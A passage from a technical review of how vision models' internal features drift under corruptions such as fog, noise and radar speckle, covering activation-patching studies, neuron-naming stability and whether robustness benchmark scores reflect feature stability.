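The difference between the models could also matter. ResNet-18 first processes small neighbourhoods of an image, whereas a vision transformer can combine distant patches in its first layer. The studies also measured different things, since one used raw channels and the other used SAE features. There is some evidence that late layers degrade more than early ones in transformers too, since Odonnat and colleagues found that the best place to attach a probe moved earlier as corruption became more severe.

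To settle the matter, one could run both tests in both models, using the same kind of feature at every layer. Let $\delta_i$ be a feature's change on image $i$, divided by its standard deviation over clean images. The average squared drift then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i^2 = \bar\delta^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\delta)$$

The term $\bar\delta^2$ measures the shift that all images share, which makes a corruption easy to detect, and the variance measures how much the shift differs from image to image. If the shared shift shrinks with depth in both models while the variance grows, the two studies agree and measured different things. If total drift grows with depth in the ResNet but shrinks in the transformer, the difference comes from the architecture.

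### Are interpretable neurons more stable?

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) gave some reason to hope that the neurons people can name are also the steadier ones. The researchers scored each neuron's interpretability by taking the five images that activated it most and using a second neural network to measure how similar they looked. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they added Gaussian noise to the images and recorded the largest change in each neuron's response. The neurons with higher interpretability scores changed less.

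The relationship was statistically significant but weak. In a related test on directions in the same layer, the rank correlation between interpretability and sensitivity to small changes in the input was −0.18, so one ranking accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Even that correlation might be due to a third factor, the size of what a neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to broad patches of blue averages over many pixels, so random noise mostly cancels out. The images that activate it most strongly also look alike, which makes it easy to name. Its stability would then come from the size of the patches rather than from its interpretability. The same neuron could be unstable in fog, which washes out colour over the whole image.

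In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary features from a ResNet-18 with two kinds of monosemantic features, which each respond to one thing. They obtained one kind from an SAE and the other by allowing only non-negative outputs during pretraining, which makes most units respond to a single class. They trained linear classifiers on clean photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on noisy ones. Classifiers using monosemantic features were more accurate under noise, and their advantage grew as the noise got stronger. The study compared whole sets of features rather than single neurons.

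This doesn't show that each feature kept its meaning. A sparse code sets small values to zero, and some of those values are noise, so a classifier may benefit even while individual features switch on and off. Zhang and colleagues also tested some real-world distribution shifts, with similar results, but they didn't check whether any feature matched its name.

### Noise can change the name a neuron gets

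A neuron's name depends on the images that people use to find it. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to those images and then named the neurons again. They used two naming methods: Network Dissection, which matches neurons to concept masks, and MILAN, which writes a short description of the image regions that activate a neuron most. These are the results for the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies places, with noise given on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

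| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection, names changed (%) | MILAN, names changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 18.4 |
| 0.02 | 6.1 | 28.7 |
| 0.05 | 17.6 | 41.8 |

People could not see even the strongest of this noise. Names changed more often in deeper layers. With Network Dissection and noise of 0.05, 6.1% of names changed one stage earlier, 0.8% two stages earlier, and none in the earliest stages. Stability also fell with depth in ResNet-18.

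The MILAN figures probably overstate the change in meaning. Srivastava and colleagues count a description as changed when an automatic similarity score falls below a cutoff, and a switch from "plants" to "green grass" counts as a change. The Network Dissection figures are easier to interpret because rerunning that method on noisy images tests meaning directly. With noise of 0.05, about 82% of the neurons passed.

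Some of the failures may be near-ties. If a neuron's overlap score is 0.11 for grass and 0.10 for plants, a slight disturbance or a few different photographs can reverse the order. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to measure this by resampling the original image set with replacement many times and naming the neuron again each time. A neuron might be named "grass" in 70% of the draws and "plants" in 30%. A study of fog could run this procedure on clean images and on foggy ones. A neuron that goes from 95% "grass" to 20% has changed more than sampling can explain, but one that goes from 55% to 45% may not have changed at all.

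### How activation patching tests for cause

None of these studies shows that a particular feature's drift made the model wrong. Activation patching can. It takes three runs of the same model:

1. Run the model on the clean image and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted image and record how much worse the output is.
3. Run it on the corrupted image again, but replace the activations of some chosen units with the stored clean ones.

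If the output improves in the third run, the drift of those units was contributing to the damage. The usual score is the share of the loss that the replacement wins back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, a model's score for "dog" might fall from 0.9 in clear air to 0.5 in fog. If restoring the fur feature raises the score to 0.7, the recovery is 50%. The recovery is negative if restoring the feature lowers the score further.

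Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, injecting corrupted activations into a clean run to see how much harm they do. In a third variant, the hold, they freeze some units at their corrupted values while restoring others to their clean values. If the improvement from restoring disappears, it depended on the frozen units changing.

### The neurons that respond to speckle

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, used patching to test whether the neurons that detect a corruption also cause errors. They studied speckle, the grain in radar images. Each radar pixel combines echoes from many small objects on the ground, and the echoes interfere, so brightness varies even where the ground is uniform. The recorded intensity is $I = RS$, where $R$ is the true reflectivity and $S$ is a random factor with a mean of 1. In their main experiments,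 $S$ also had a standard deviation of 1, which is heavy noise.

Singh and Krishna used SARMAE, a vision transformer pretrained on radar images. It takes in a quarter of an image's patches and predicts the pixels of the rest. They generated simple scenes of edges, stripes and blocks so that they knew the true values, and scored each prediction by its correlation with them. In one set of 72 scenes, the correlation was 0.951 without speckle and 0.678 with it.

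Each of the transformer's 12 layers contains a small network (an MLP) with 3,072 neurons. Singh and Krishna surveyed all 36,864 neurons, examined strong responders from every layer, and found 38 that respond selectively to speckle. They found that most of these neurons detect the long tail of very dark values that speckle has on a logarithmic scale. When they gave another pattern the same pixel values as speckle, the neurons still responded strongly. When they kept the average and the spread but made the tail symmetric or flipped it, 37 of the 38 responded less.

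These are interpretable features for a corruption, and 36 of them stayed selective when most of the image was hidden. If their drift caused the damage, restoring their clean values should have improved the predictions. Instead, the predictions became slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5% (95% interval −4.9% to −0.1%).

### The neurons that recover the scene

Restoring every neuron in the first layer's MLP recovered about 80% of the lost correlation, so Singh and Krishna searched there for a smaller set. They estimated each neuron's effect with a gradient:

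$$s_i = \sum_t \big(a^{\text{clean}}_{it} - a^{\text{speckled}}_{it}\big)\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial a_{it}}$$

Here $a_{it}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at patch $t$, and $r$ is the correlation with the truth. A neuron has a high attribution score only if speckle has changed its activation and undoing that change should improve the prediction. Restoring the 64 neurons with the highest scores, about 2% of the layer, recovered 44.1% of the lost correlation on new scenes. None of the 36 speckle-selective neurons was among these 64.

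On another set of scenes, they compared several ways of choosing 64 neurons from the same layer:

| Neurons restored | Lost correlation recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest attribution | 44.7 |
| Changed most under speckle | 29.1 |
| Most active | 13.4 |
| Chosen at random (three sets) | 0.2 to 5.1 |

The neurons that drifted most accounted for a fair part of the damage, but the neurons that specifically detect speckle did not. A neuron that tracks the edge of a field, for example, can change a lot when speckle obscures the edge, even though it doesn't detect speckle itself. In a second model, a masked autoencoder pretrained on ImageNet photographs, large drift was a poor guide to which neurons caused errors. Restoring the neurons that had changed most recovered −1.1% or 4.4%, depending on how the researchers scaled the input, while restoring those with the highest attribution recovered 18.0%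 or 12.1%. The best layer for restoration also moved from the first to the third.

The comparison between the 36 neurons and the 64 isn't quite fair, since all 64 come from the layer where restoration works best and only three of the 36 do. Singh and Krishna ran another comparison that excluded the first layer and used equal numbers of neurons. Restoring the neurons chosen by attribution still recovered 18.8%, while restoring those chosen by selectivity recovered −3.1%.

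In tests of what the 64 neurons encode, 11 followed local brightness, 14 followed edges or their orientation, and 39 fitted neither description. An engineer who monitored only the neurons with a clear description could miss most of the ones that matter.

Restoring 64 neurons is a big change to the layer, so activations from any speckle-free image might help by making the layer look normal again. To check, Singh and Krishna put in clean activations from a different scene of the same type, such as another pattern of stripes. They measured each replacement by its effect on the layer's output and scaled down the larger one at every patch, so that the right and wrong scenes caused changes of equal size. Activations from the right scene recovered 44.4% of the loss. Those from the wrong scene gave −20.2%, which is worse than leaving the speckle alone. The benefit therefore comes from information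 about the particular scene.

Restoring the 64 neurons might still have worked by reducing the response of speckle detectors later in the model. But when Singh and Krishna restored the 64 while holding all 36 speckle-selective neurons at their speckled values, 96.5% of the gain remained. By contrast, when they held the information that three attention heads pass on in the part of the model that draws the prediction, 37.4% of the gain disappeared.

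The 96.5% figure has three limitations. Restoring the 64 neurons changed the selective neurons only modestly, so holding the selective neurons at their speckled values reversed little. In each layer, the reversed change was at most 29% of the size of the original restoration. The hold also leaves those speckled values in the model, so it doesn't test what would happen without the selective neurons. Finally, the search for speckle detectors was not exhaustive.

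### Repair and damage in classification

The results come from radar images and mostly from reconstruction, which requires getting every pixel right, whereas a classifier can lose a lot of detail and still work. The study also added artificial speckle to the real radar images, because their existing speckle did too little measurable damage to test a repair. On these images, the same 64 neurons recovered 28.0% of the loss for one satellite system and 35.0% for another, with smoothed images used in place of the ground truth.

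For classification, Singh and Krishna trained a linear probe to recognise 19 types of land cover from SARMAE's features. Speckle lowered the probe's average precision from 47.75 to 28.22. Restoring the 64 neurons produced no clear gain (−0.19 points, with an interval from −1.37 to 0.88), while restoring the whole first MLP added 4.28 points.

They also injected speckled activations into clean runs, and here the results look quite different:

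| Neurons | Loss recovered by restoring clean values (%) | Loss caused by injecting speckled values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole first MLP | 21.9 | 100.4 |
| The 64 that helped reconstruction | −1.0 | 14.6 |
| The 64 that changed most | −1.1 | 39.4 |
| All 38 speckle-selective neurons | 4.8 | 31.7 |
| 64 random neurons | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Giving only the speckle-selective neurons their speckled values did considerable damage, but restoring those neurons gave no clear benefit (4.8%, 95% interval −4.4% to 9.7%).

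These two findings are compatible. Suppose a classifier outputs "forest" only if two signals are both correct. Speckle corrupts both, so repairing only one doesn't bring the label back. But in a clean image, corrupting either one is enough to remove the label. Restoration tests whether fixing a set of neurons is enough to help, and injection tests whether corrupting that set is enough to harm.

Singh and Krishna conclude that the neurons that respond most clearly to speckle are not the ones worth correcting. Their evidence supports this for reconstruction, but it would be wrong to call the drift of these neurons harmless, at least in classification. The injections weren't matched for size, though, so the neurons that changed most may have done more harm simply because their injected errors were larger.

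Correcting neurons was a weak practical remedy, even for reconstruction. Patching needs the clean image, which is unavailable in practice, so Singh and Krishna trained a linear model to predict the 64 clean activations from the speckled ones. It recovered 20.6% of the lost correlation. Smoothing the input image with a basic filter instead recovered 47.6% and did less harm to clean images.

### The answer depends on the corruption

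Researchers who use patching often add noise only to create a contrast with the clean run, but their choice of corruption can change the result. In *Where To Look*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) applied patching to individual image patches in the vision encoders of several visual question-answering models. They corrupted the images with either diffusion noise or blur and recorded the recovery from the most influential patch. Average recovery was 0.54 with noise and 0.80 with blur for Qwen-2.5, but 0.95 with noise and 0.64 with blur for LLaVA-1.5.

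The noise results had standard deviations of almost 0.4 between runs for both models, so the exact differences mean little. For both corruptions, influential patches often lay outside the object being asked about. For example, a patch of grass might matter a great deal to a question about a dog. Across 100 examples with CLIP, the correlation between a patch's influence and its overlap with the object was only 0.06.

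If neurons' influence changes between noise and blur, neurons found with one corruption may not matter for another. The speckle study suggests that similar textures may share influential neurons. The 64 neurons chosen for speckle recovered 37.6% of the loss when another pattern carried speckle's pixel values, and 32.7% when the texture had a symmetric tail. Fog and motion blur resemble speckle much less than these two test patterns do.

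The recovery score also becomes unreliable when a corruption does little harm, because the score's denominator is then close to zero. If fog lowers a dog score from 0.90 to 0.89, a random change of 0.01 counts as a recovery of 100%. Singh and Krishna set a minimum loss in advance and skipped the restoration test on unaltered radar images that fell below that minimum. A study of light fog would need a similar rule.

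Patching can also test a named feature directly. Suppose an SAE's grass feature has activity $z_k$ on a clean patch and $z'_k$ on the foggy version, and its direction in activation space is $d_k$. One can leave the rest of the foggy activation $a'$ alone and restore only the grass:

$$a' + (z_k - z'_k)\,d_k$$

ImageNet-C supplies the clean and foggy pairs. A wrong-scene control could take $z_k$ from a clean photograph of a different lawn and scale the change to the same size. The test should also include injection, because the land-cover results show that a feature can do harm even when repairing only that feature doesn't help.

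## Does feature stability predict accuracy on robustness benchmarks?

Robustness benchmarks measure only the accuracy of a model's final labels. If accuracy in bad weather were linked to feature stability, an engineer could use a model's published score as a rough sign of whether its grass feature still works in fog. Researchers have looked for this link across corruptions, images and models, and found it in some comparisons but not others. Nearly all of them measured whole embeddings (the complete vector a model computes for an image) rather than named features.

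### What robustness benchmarks score

The standard score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE). Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of a reference model, an early convolutional network called AlexNet. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of images that the classifier labels wrongly under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

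$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mCE is its average over the 15 corruption types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a lower score is better. In 2019, ResNet-50 scored 76.7.

A low mCE can come from losing little accuracy under corruption or simply from being accurate to begin with. On clean images, ResNet-50 got 23.9% of labels wrong and AlexNet 43.5%, so ResNet-50 made about 55% as many errors. Under corruption it made about 77% as many, so its advantage had shrunk. To measure the loss alone, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing:

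$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s}\left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

By this measure, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

The relative score is better for comparison with feature drift, because both measure change from clean images. Suppose one model's error rises from 10% to 40% in fog and another's rises from 30% to 45%. The first model has the lower mCE but lost twice as much accuracy. If its features also drifted more, greater drift would correspond to a worse relative score but a better mCE.

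Two later benchmarks change the corruptions but still score the model's output. ImageNet-C-bar uses ten new corruption types that look unlike the original 15, which makes it harder for a training method to do well just because its training images resemble the test images. 3D Common Corruptions (3DCC) accounts for the depth of each part of a scene, so that fog, for example, thickens with distance.

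Many recent papers leave out AlexNet and report plain accuracy at severity 5. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* gives these figures for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and for a CLIP model with the same architecture:

| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | ViT-B/16, accuracy (%) | CLIP ViT-B/16, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 56.7 | 13.0 |
| Glass blur | 35.6 | 15.8 |
| Motion blur | 53.1 | 25.0 |
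| Snow | 62.2 | 32.6 |
| Fog | 65.7 | 37.0 |
| Brightness | 77.6 | 55.0 |
| Contrast | 32.6 | 17.6 |
| Mean of all 15 types | 55.5 | 25.7 |

In the same comparison, the best method for adapting a model to unlabelled test images raised the ViT's mean to 66.1%. Stronger encoders also exist, such as DINOv3.

Accuracy depends only on the top label, so it can fail to reflect large changes even in the output. The same paper reports calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In fog, the ViT's calibration error was 48 percentage points, which shows that its output had changed a great deal, although 65.7% of its labels were still right. At that accuracy, a model can be overconfident by at most 34.3 points on average, so part of the gap must come from correct labels given with too little confidence.

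### Large harmless drift and small harmful drift

Suppose the last layer of a model has two units with activations $a$, and the classifier predicts "dog" when the score $w\cdot a$ is positive. With $w=(1,0)$, the classifier uses only the first unit. A clean photograph of a dog has activations $a=(1,10)$, so its score is 1.

If fog moves the activation 15 units to $(1,-5)$, its cosine similarity with the clean activation is about −0.96. The usual measures would all show a large change in the representation, but the score is still 1 and the label is still "dog".

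If noise instead moves the activation to $(-0.2,10)$, the distance is only 1.2 units and the cosine similarity is 0.99, but the score is −0.2 and the label is wrong.

Only the part of the drift that lies along $w$ affects the score. With $\Delta$ for the drift and $\theta$ for its angle to $w$, the score changes by

$$w\cdot\Delta = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta$$

With more than two classes, the direction that matters is the difference between the weights of the predicted class $j$ and those of a rival class $k$. The margin is the amount by which the predicted class is ahead, and the rival overtakes it when

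$$-(w_j-w_k)\cdot\Delta > \text{margin}$$

The predicted label cannot change if $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is smaller than the margin divided by $\lVert w_j-w_k\rVert$ for every competing class. In the two-unit example this limit is 1, and the noise moved the activation by 1.2. A drift above the limit may or may not change the label, depending on its direction. Cosine similarity without the margin gives no such guarantee, since the label changed even at a similarity of 0.99. For an earlier layer, the gradient of the margin replaces $w_j-w_k$, at least for small changes.

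### The same predictions can come from different representations

A benchmark score also can't reveal how stable a model's features are, because two models can give identical predictions with different features. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proves this with a simple construction. Write the model as $c(h(x))$, where $h$ computes the representation and $c$ turns it into a label. Now add any extra quantity $q(x)$ to the representation and have the classifier ignore it:

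$$h^q(x) = (h(x),\,q(x)), \qquad c^q(u,v) = c(u)$$

Every prediction is the same as before, so the mCE is also unchanged. If $q$ is the brightness of the photograph multiplied by a million, the new representation changes enormously when the light dims. If $q$ is a huge constant, the cosine similarity between the new representations of any two photographs is nearly 1.

Under Sevetlidis's general criterion, we can infer a property of the representation from the predictions only if every permitted representation that yields those predictions has the property. Feature stability does not meet this criterion unless something else, such as the architecture or the training objective, restricts the representation.

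Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, reach a related result that is directly relevant to noisy images. They study two-layer linear networks, where the hidden activation is $W_1x$ and the output is $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations but not the output, because $Q^{-1}$ and $Q$ cancel.

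Now add random noise $\xi$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to each input value. The output is off by $W_2W_1\xi$, and the expected squared size of this error is

$$\sigma^2\,\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$$

In a linear network with two weight matrices, robustness to noisy inputs depends only on the product of the matrices. Two such networks can therefore be equally robust even though noise moves their hidden activations by very different amounts.

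Braun and colleagues show that the networks least sensitive to noise in their weights minimise $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, where $X$ holds the training inputs, and that this fixes the hidden representation up to rotations and reflections. But Bau and colleagues found that a rotation can remove most of a layer's concept detectors, so even these networks could differ in which neurons people can match to a concept.

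Nonlinear networks also have this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits, then altered its hidden layer until the activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's labels for the training set. They had to optimise for this result, though, while ordinary training from small weights produced a hidden layer that reflected the digit classes. These results show that features can drift without a change in accuracy, but finding out how often this happens requires measuring real models.

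### Do corruptions that cause more drift also cause more errors?

The strongest correlation comes from *Mint*, where the variance between classes in CLIP's embeddings correlated with accuracy at 0.98 across the 76 settings of CIFAR-100-C.

However, the variance within classes also had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy, because more severe corruption lowers both. Otherwise, one would expect a negative correlation, since a smaller spread within each class should make the classes easier to separate.

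Calculating a single correlation across all severities can be misleading. Suppose fog causes a drift of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at the five severities and an error of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. At each severity, noise causes one more unit of drift than fog but an error five percentage points lower. The correlation between drift and error over all ten conditions is 0.87, even though the corruption with more drift causes fewer errors at every severity.

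*Mint* also offers a theory of why variance collapses. It treats an image's vector as a sum of four parts: a class signal $\mu$ whose sign depends on the class, $d_{irr}$ features unrelated to the class, a shift $\delta$ that corruption adds to every image, and random noise in $d_{noise}$ dimensions. CLIP then scales the whole vector to length 1. At severity $s$, the variance between two classes is

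$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_{irr} + s^2\left(\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + d_{noise}\right)}$$

As $s$ grows, the corruption takes up more of the fixed length, leaving less for the class. If $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is 10, $d_{irr}$ is 30, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is 40 and $d_{noise}$ is 20, the variance falls from 0.25 on clean images to 0.10 at $s=1$ and 0.036 at $s=2$.

But in this theory the class signal keeps its correct sign on every image, so a classifier that used only that signal would make no mistakes at any severity, however far the variance fell. Errors appear only if the classifier also responds to the shift or the noise, as CLIP's text vectors may well do. The theorem therefore explains the collapse but doesn't show that it causes errors.

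The adaptation method in the same paper is better evidence that the variance between classes affects accuracy. It adjusts some of CLIP's normalisation weights to raise the variance between the classes that the model itself predicts, and this improved accuracy across several corruption benchmarks and versions of CLIP. The adjustment also changes the relative weight of the embedding's dimensions, so the higher variance may not explain all of the improvement.

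*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* measures drift directly and then controls for severity. For each image, it averages the patch vectors after every block of a ViT-B/16, which gives one vector $h_l$ per layer. The drift at layer $l$ is the average distance between corrupted and clean vectors, divided by the average length of the clean ones:

$$\delta_l = \frac{\sum_i\lVert h_l(x'_i)-h_l(x_i)\rVert}{\sum_i\lVert h_l(x_i)\rVert}$$

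The paper averages this over all layers and compares it with the error rate in each of the 75 corrupted conditions. To remove the effect of severity, it subtracts the mean drift and the mean error of each severity level and computes the correlation again:

| Dataset | All 75 conditions | After removing severity | 95% interval after removing severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.39 to 0.83 |
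| ImageNet-C | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.19 to 0.77 |

The intervals come from resampling whole corruption types, which is the right choice because the five severities of a corruption such as fog are not independent observations. On ImageNet-C, drift accounts for about 61% of the variation in error before correcting for severity and 28% after. The link seems real, but much of the original correlation came from severity.

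The corrected correlation may still be too high. The benchmark defines its five levels separately for each corruption, so level 5 of one need not be as strong as level 5 of another. The ViT in the accuracy table classified 77.6% of images correctly at level 5 brightness but only 35.6% at level 5 glass blur. Subtracting the level 5 average doesn't remove this difference, so some of the remaining correlation could arise because harsher corruptions both change features more and lower accuracy more.

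The same researchers also tried to reduce the drift by adding small adapters to the frozen ViT and training them to bring the hidden vectors of corrupted images closer to those of the clean originals. They tested each set of adapters on a corruption type left out of its training. Mean accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 rose from 55.5% to 60.7%, so reducing drift seems to help on the whole. But the training also pulled the model's outputs on corrupted images towards its outputs on the clean originals, which alone could explain some of the gain.

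Fog was an exception. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 63.6%, even though two summary measures of the hidden vectors' path through the layers moved back towards their clean values. The adapters may have corrected harmless drift and disturbed something the classifier needed.

### Do images that drift more get different labels?

*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* averages over all the images in each condition, so its correlations can't show whether the images whose features drift furthest are also the ones the model gets wrong. Fog might cause more drift and more errors than brightness does on average, even if the misclassified foggy images aren't the ones that drifted furthest.

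*Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) compares drift with decisions image by image. It turns CLIP into a road hazard detector using two lists of phrases, one describing hazards, such as a cyclist in the lane, and the other describing safe scenes, such as a clear lane ahead. The hazard score $\Lambda$ is the image's highest similarity to a hazard phrase minus its highest similarity to a safe one, and a positive score counts as a hazard.

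Richards took 2,000 photographs from a driving dataset, BDD100K, and applied seven corruptions at five severities. For each pair of images, Richards computed the distance between the two embeddings (embedding drift), the change in the hazard score (margin drift), and whether the verdict changed:

| Corruption | Rank correlation of embedding drift and margin drift | Verdict changed (%) | Hazard to safe (%) | Safe to hazard (%) |
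|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4 | 12.0 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2 | 20.1 | 4.2 |
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| Downsampling | 0.62 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.27 | 17.8 | 2.5 | 15.3 |

Embedding drift predicts margin drift moderately well under JPEG compression but poorly in fog, where the ranking by one accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the ranking by the other. Fog and JPEG compression nevertheless changed the same number of verdicts. Motion blur changed the most, and it was nearly five times as likely to hide a hazard as to produce a false one. This difference matters a good deal to a driver, but embedding distance can't capture it because it has no sign.

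The correlations seem to pool all five severities. If so, they too arise partly because drift and margin changes both grow with severity. The percentages compare each verdict with the one for the clean photograph, because there were no labels for whether a hazard was really present, so some changes in verdict may have corrected a mistake.

Richards's data also show the importance of direction in a real model. As long as the best-matching phrases stay the same, the change in score obeys

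$$|\Lambda(x)-\Lambda(x')| \le L\,\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert$$

where $f$ gives the image embedding and $L$ is the distance between the two phrases' text vectors. Equality would require all the drift to lie along the decision direction. Richards estimated $L$ at 0.70 to 1.10, depending on the phrases. In the plotted data, the change in score was never more than roughly 0.05 to 0.07 times the embedding drift. So even in the worst cases, only a tenth of the drift or less lay along the decision direction. That is less surprising than it may sound, because most directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. But it means that the size of the whole drift consists almost entirely of movement that the decision ignores.

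Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, report that models that answer questions about images can give the same answer even when their internal representations change substantially. They tested shifts, crops, scaling, rotation and text written over the image, but not weather or blur, so their results are only indirect evidence about natural corruptions.

For a model called Qwen3-VL-2B, they compared the drift of each altered image with the average distance between unrelated images:

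| Change to the image | Drift, as % of distance between unrelated images | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Padding or cropping | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Scaling | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Scaling and padding | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Rotation | 8.8 | 12.2 |
| Text overlay | 77.7 | 19.2 |

With the text overlay, the representation moved on average most of the way to that of an unrelated image, yet about four in five answers stayed the same. That supports the paper's title, but the overlay is an unusual case because it writes a suggested answer on the picture, and a model that can read should represent that text. These drift figures also come from the model's freely written answers, so part of the drift may be different wording. Just before the model began an open-ended answer, the cosine similarity between original and overlaid images averaged 0.87, compared with 0.99 for shifted images.

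The table also contains evidence that drift and changed answers are linked, because the six changes rank in the same order on both measures. The relation is far from proportional, since the overlay caused nearly nine times as much drift as rotation but only 1.6 times as many changed answers. Here too, drift is more informative about which kind of change is harmful than about what will happen to a particular image.

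A benchmark that reports accuracy shows only the net effect of changed answers, so it would have missed most of the changes here. Among 27,944 answers about shifted images, 694 went from right to wrong and 618 went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points, although 6.2% of the answers had changed.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second dataset, ImageNet-P, that avoids this problem. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames with small changes, such as a slow tilt or gradually falling snow. For most of these sequences, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different labels:

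$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big]$$

Here $m$ is the number of sequences and $n$ the number of frames in each. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so a change from right to wrong can't cancel one from wrong to right. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared architectures and found that stability on ImageNet-P was distinct from robustness on ImageNet-C. A study of feature drift would benefit from reporting flips alongside accuracy, because flips and drift both compare two versions of the same image.

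### Are models with steadier embeddings more robust?

A comparison of video models suggests that an encoder whose embeddings change less under corruption can be the wrong choice. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) tested four encoders of similar size that had learned from video in different ways. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 learn to predict the internal features of hidden parts of a video. VideoPrism learns to match videos with text and to fill in masked parts, and VideoMAEv2 learns to reconstruct missing pixels.

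The researchers froze each encoder and trained a small probe of the same design on top of it to recognise 174 actions, such as pushing something to the left. They then applied motion blur, snow, pixelation, impulse noise, brightness and elastic distortion to 500 videos at three severities. VideoPrism's features kept a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with their clean versions even at the highest severity, but it lost the most accuracy. The V-JEPA models had lower cosine similarities, yet V-JEPA 2.1 was the most accurate at every severity. On a second dataset, of kitchen activities filmed from the cook's point of view, VideoPrism again had the highest similarity but retained the least of its accuracy.

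Alrasheed and colleagues suggest that VideoPrism's training pulls all views of the same concept together, which keeps its features stable but removes details that separate similar actions. A simpler geometric explanation may also be that all of VideoPrism's embeddings share a large common part, which would keep the cosine high however much the rest changed, as the one huge unit did in the lawn example. Subtracting the average vector before computing the cosine would test this.

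In a separate test that removed patches from the videos, VideoPrism's similarity stayed above 0.98 while its accuracy fell to 2.7%, compared with 46.1% for V-JEPA 2.1. This makes high cosine similarity hard to trust as evidence of robustness, although missing patches aren't a natural corruption in the sense used here.

The video study also limits what one can infer from *Mint*. On clean videos, VideoMAEv2 had the highest Fisher ratio (the variance between classes relative to the variance within them), but with a linear probe it was less accurate than the V-JEPA models. Variance between classes is therefore not a reliable way to rank different models, even though it tracks accuracy closely when one model faces many corruptions.

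Four encoders are too few for a general rule. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, compared 170 vision models, using a different kind of stability that requires only clean images. Raju splits an encoder's units into two random halves, $A$ and $B$, and computes the distance between every pair of images in each half. The score is the average rank correlation between the two sets of distances over many random splits:

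$$S = \mathbb{E}_{A,B}\big[\rho\big(D^{(A)},D^{(B)}\big)\big]$$

A score near 1 means that the two halves of the units arrange the images in much the same way. This redundancy might help when a corruption damages some of the units.

Raju tested this on 19 corruption types at severity 5, measuring the drop in LogME from clean to corrupted images rather than accuracy. LogME estimates how well a linear classifier would do on a model's features. After controlling for clean LogME, the correlation between geometric stability and this drop was −0.03 on CIFAR-100-C (95% interval −0.20 to 0.27) and 0.26 on CIFAR-10-C (0.08 to 0.43). The positive correlation on CIFAR-10-C means that more stable models tended to have slightly larger drops. Raju concludes that there is no consistent link.

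This is evidence against predicting robustness from clean images alone. It is weaker evidence about feature drift, because Raju never compared a feature's activity on clean and corrupted versions of the same image. A model could have highly redundant units that still all drift together in fog.

More accurate models aren't necessarily more stable. In tests by Wani and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the 2-billion-parameter version (65.4% against 61.7%), but at least one alteration changed its answer for 47.6% of images, compared with 37.6% for the smaller model. Two other model families showed a similar pattern, with larger models being more accurate but also more likely to change their answers when an image was altered.

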